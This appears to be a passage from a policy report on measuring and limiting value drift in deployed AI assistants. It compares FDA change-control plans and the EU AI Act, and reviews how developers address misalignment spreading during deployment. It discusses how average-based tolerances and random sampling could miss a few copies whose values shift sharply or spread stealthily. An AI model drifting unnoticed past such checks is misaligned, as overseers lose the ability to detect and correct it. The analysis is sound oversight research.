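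Companies can't test every copy this thoroughly, but they can test a random sample. A looser limit suits individual copies, since individuals change faster than averages. If people change in small steps at the Dutch rate of 0.18 SD a year, about one person in twenty changes by more than 0.36 SD in a year. Detecting a change that large takes about 120 answers per value. If evaluators tested 300 randomly chosen copies and none had changed by more than 0.36 SD, probably fewer than 1% of all copies had. The average across copies would still have to meet the stricter limit of 0.06 SD.

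Deleting a copy's notes is a simpler remedy than retraining, but it also erases what the agent has learned about its user. It can't reverse decisions the agent has already made or remove notes that other agents have copied. Restoring an earlier backup of the notes loses less than deleting them all.

Reviewing the notes as agents write them might prevent some resets. But Imas warns that operators are unlikely to read the notes closely, because agents both write and use them, and that heavy filtering could remove the information that makes them useful. A reviewer looking for political statements would also have missed most of the notes in the experiment on repetitive work. Testing how an agent answers after reading its notes is probably more reliable than judging the notes by their wording.

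### Medical devices that change after approval

Regulators already have rules for products that keep changing. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a medical device together with a plan for its future changes. Congress added this power to the law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; current version August 2025) explains how to write such a plan for a device that uses AI. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an approved plan can break the law.

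In a plan, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, the methods it will use to develop and test them, and the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

Much of this resembles the tolerance for the monthly assistant. The FDA recommends comparing each modified device with both the original device and the last modified version, which guards against small changes adding up over time. The manufacturer sets the criteria for passing before it makes the change. If an update fails and the manufacturer can't fix the problem, it records the failure and does not release the update. It can repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

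The guidance also covers devices that update themselves automatically, and the FDA suggests limits on how far those updates can go. Manufacturers have to state whether a change will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals or patients. If it will differ, they also have to state which local conditions justify the difference. An AI developer could make the same distinction between weight updates, which reach every copy of a model, and notes that belong to a single copy.

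The plans cover safety and effectiveness, including unwanted bias between groups of patients, but not values as such. They could still catch some value change indirectly. Suppose that after an update, a program that reads skin images misses fewer cancers but sends more healthy people for biopsies. In effect, the program now gives more weight to security. The manufacturer would see this as a change in two error rates, and the plan's criteria would determine whether it was acceptable. An assistant that gives life advice has no comparable error rates, so its developer would have to measure its values directly.

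### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess students. The provider must show in a conformity assessment that its system meets them. The Act distinguishes ordinary changes from substantial modifications. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

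Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification to an AI system requires a new assessment. *Article 43* exempts changes to systems that continue to learn if the provider determined those changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes beforehand. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law, amended Article 43, but the European Commission's page still displays the earlier text with a warning, so the wording of the exemption may have changed.

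The requirements do not apply yet. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, says they will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no method that can guarantee how far a given amount of further training will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon. A provider can instead promise to test each update after training and release it only if its changes are within the limits. This works for the monthly assistant because there is time between training and release. A system that updates its weights during use has no such interval, so its operator would have to test it often and be able to stop it from learning.

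The exemption also depends on how the provider writes its first assessment. Schnurr (2026) observes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that providers can choose how broad to make this assessment. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer regularly retrains its hiring software on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift the results for different demographic groups. Whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on what the provider planned for. A very broad plan could allow almost any change, so a numerical limit on total change from a fixed reference version would add a constraint that the Act's definition lacks.

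In another of Schnurr's examples, a permitted change to one system can affect another that nobody has modified. A hospital uses one program to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to watch for deterioration afterwards. The second uses the first's estimates to set its alarm levels. If a planned update recalibrates the estimates, the alarms may become less reliable even though their own software hasn't changed. A tolerance for one assistant likewise doesn't cover the effects on other agents that act on its answers.

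The Act offers even less for a general-purpose assistant. Schnurr notes that such systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved state to compare them with. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a way to decide when a modified general-purpose model counts as a new one, based on changes in its capabilities. They recognise that a model's tendencies could change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave that to future work and the choice of threshold to policymakers.

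| | FDA change control plan | EU AI Act | Tolerance for the monthly assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The original device, and also the last modified version | The system as first assessed | The approved reference version |
| Change allowed without new approval | Changes in the approved plan | Planned changes, and others that are not substantial | Change within the limits |
| If a change goes too far | The manufacturer does not release it, or applies again | The provider needs a new assessment | The company holds it back or restores the old version |
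| Whether values count | Only if they affect safety or effectiveness | Only if they affect the requirements or intended purpose | Yes, directly |

An assistant whose benevolence fell by 0.3 SD could therefore stay outside both sets of rules if nobody used it as a medical device or for a high-risk purpose.

### What developers publish about drift

AI developers publish system cards and risk reports, which describe how they tested a model and what dangers they found. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* examines whether these documents address the risk that a model starts out with largely harmless motivations but develops dangerous ones that become widespread during use. Of the five companies it covers, only Anthropic discussed this risk for a particular model, in its risk report on Claude Mythos. The documents for Google DeepMind's Gemini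 3.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, xAI's Grok 4.1 and Meta's Muse Spark did not, although Google DeepMind had mentioned "goal drift" in a separate safety paper.

Redwood Research considers most of Anthropic's analysis good but objects that the report's overall risk assessment never refers to it. It recommends that the assessment also cover whether a model's motivations stay stable throughout its use, instead of assuming they do. Anthropic's main reason for reassurance was that Mythos could not plan well or stealthily enough for a change in its motivations to spread unnoticed. That may have been true, but it is not evidence about whether the model's values are stable, and it becomes a weaker reason as models improve.

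Redwood Research's review mentions no company that limits how much a model's values may change from one version to the next. The review covers only a few documents, and several of the models it discusses now have successors, so a developer may have published such a limit elsewhere or since.

A tolerance based on averages could also miss the danger that worries Redwood Research. If one copy in a thousand moved by 3 SD and the others did not change, the average would move by only 0.003 SD, a twentieth of the yearly limit. A random sample of 300 copies would have only about a 26% chance of including at least one copy that had changed. To find changes this rare, a company would have to monitor its copies at work and check their actions against the fixed commitments.
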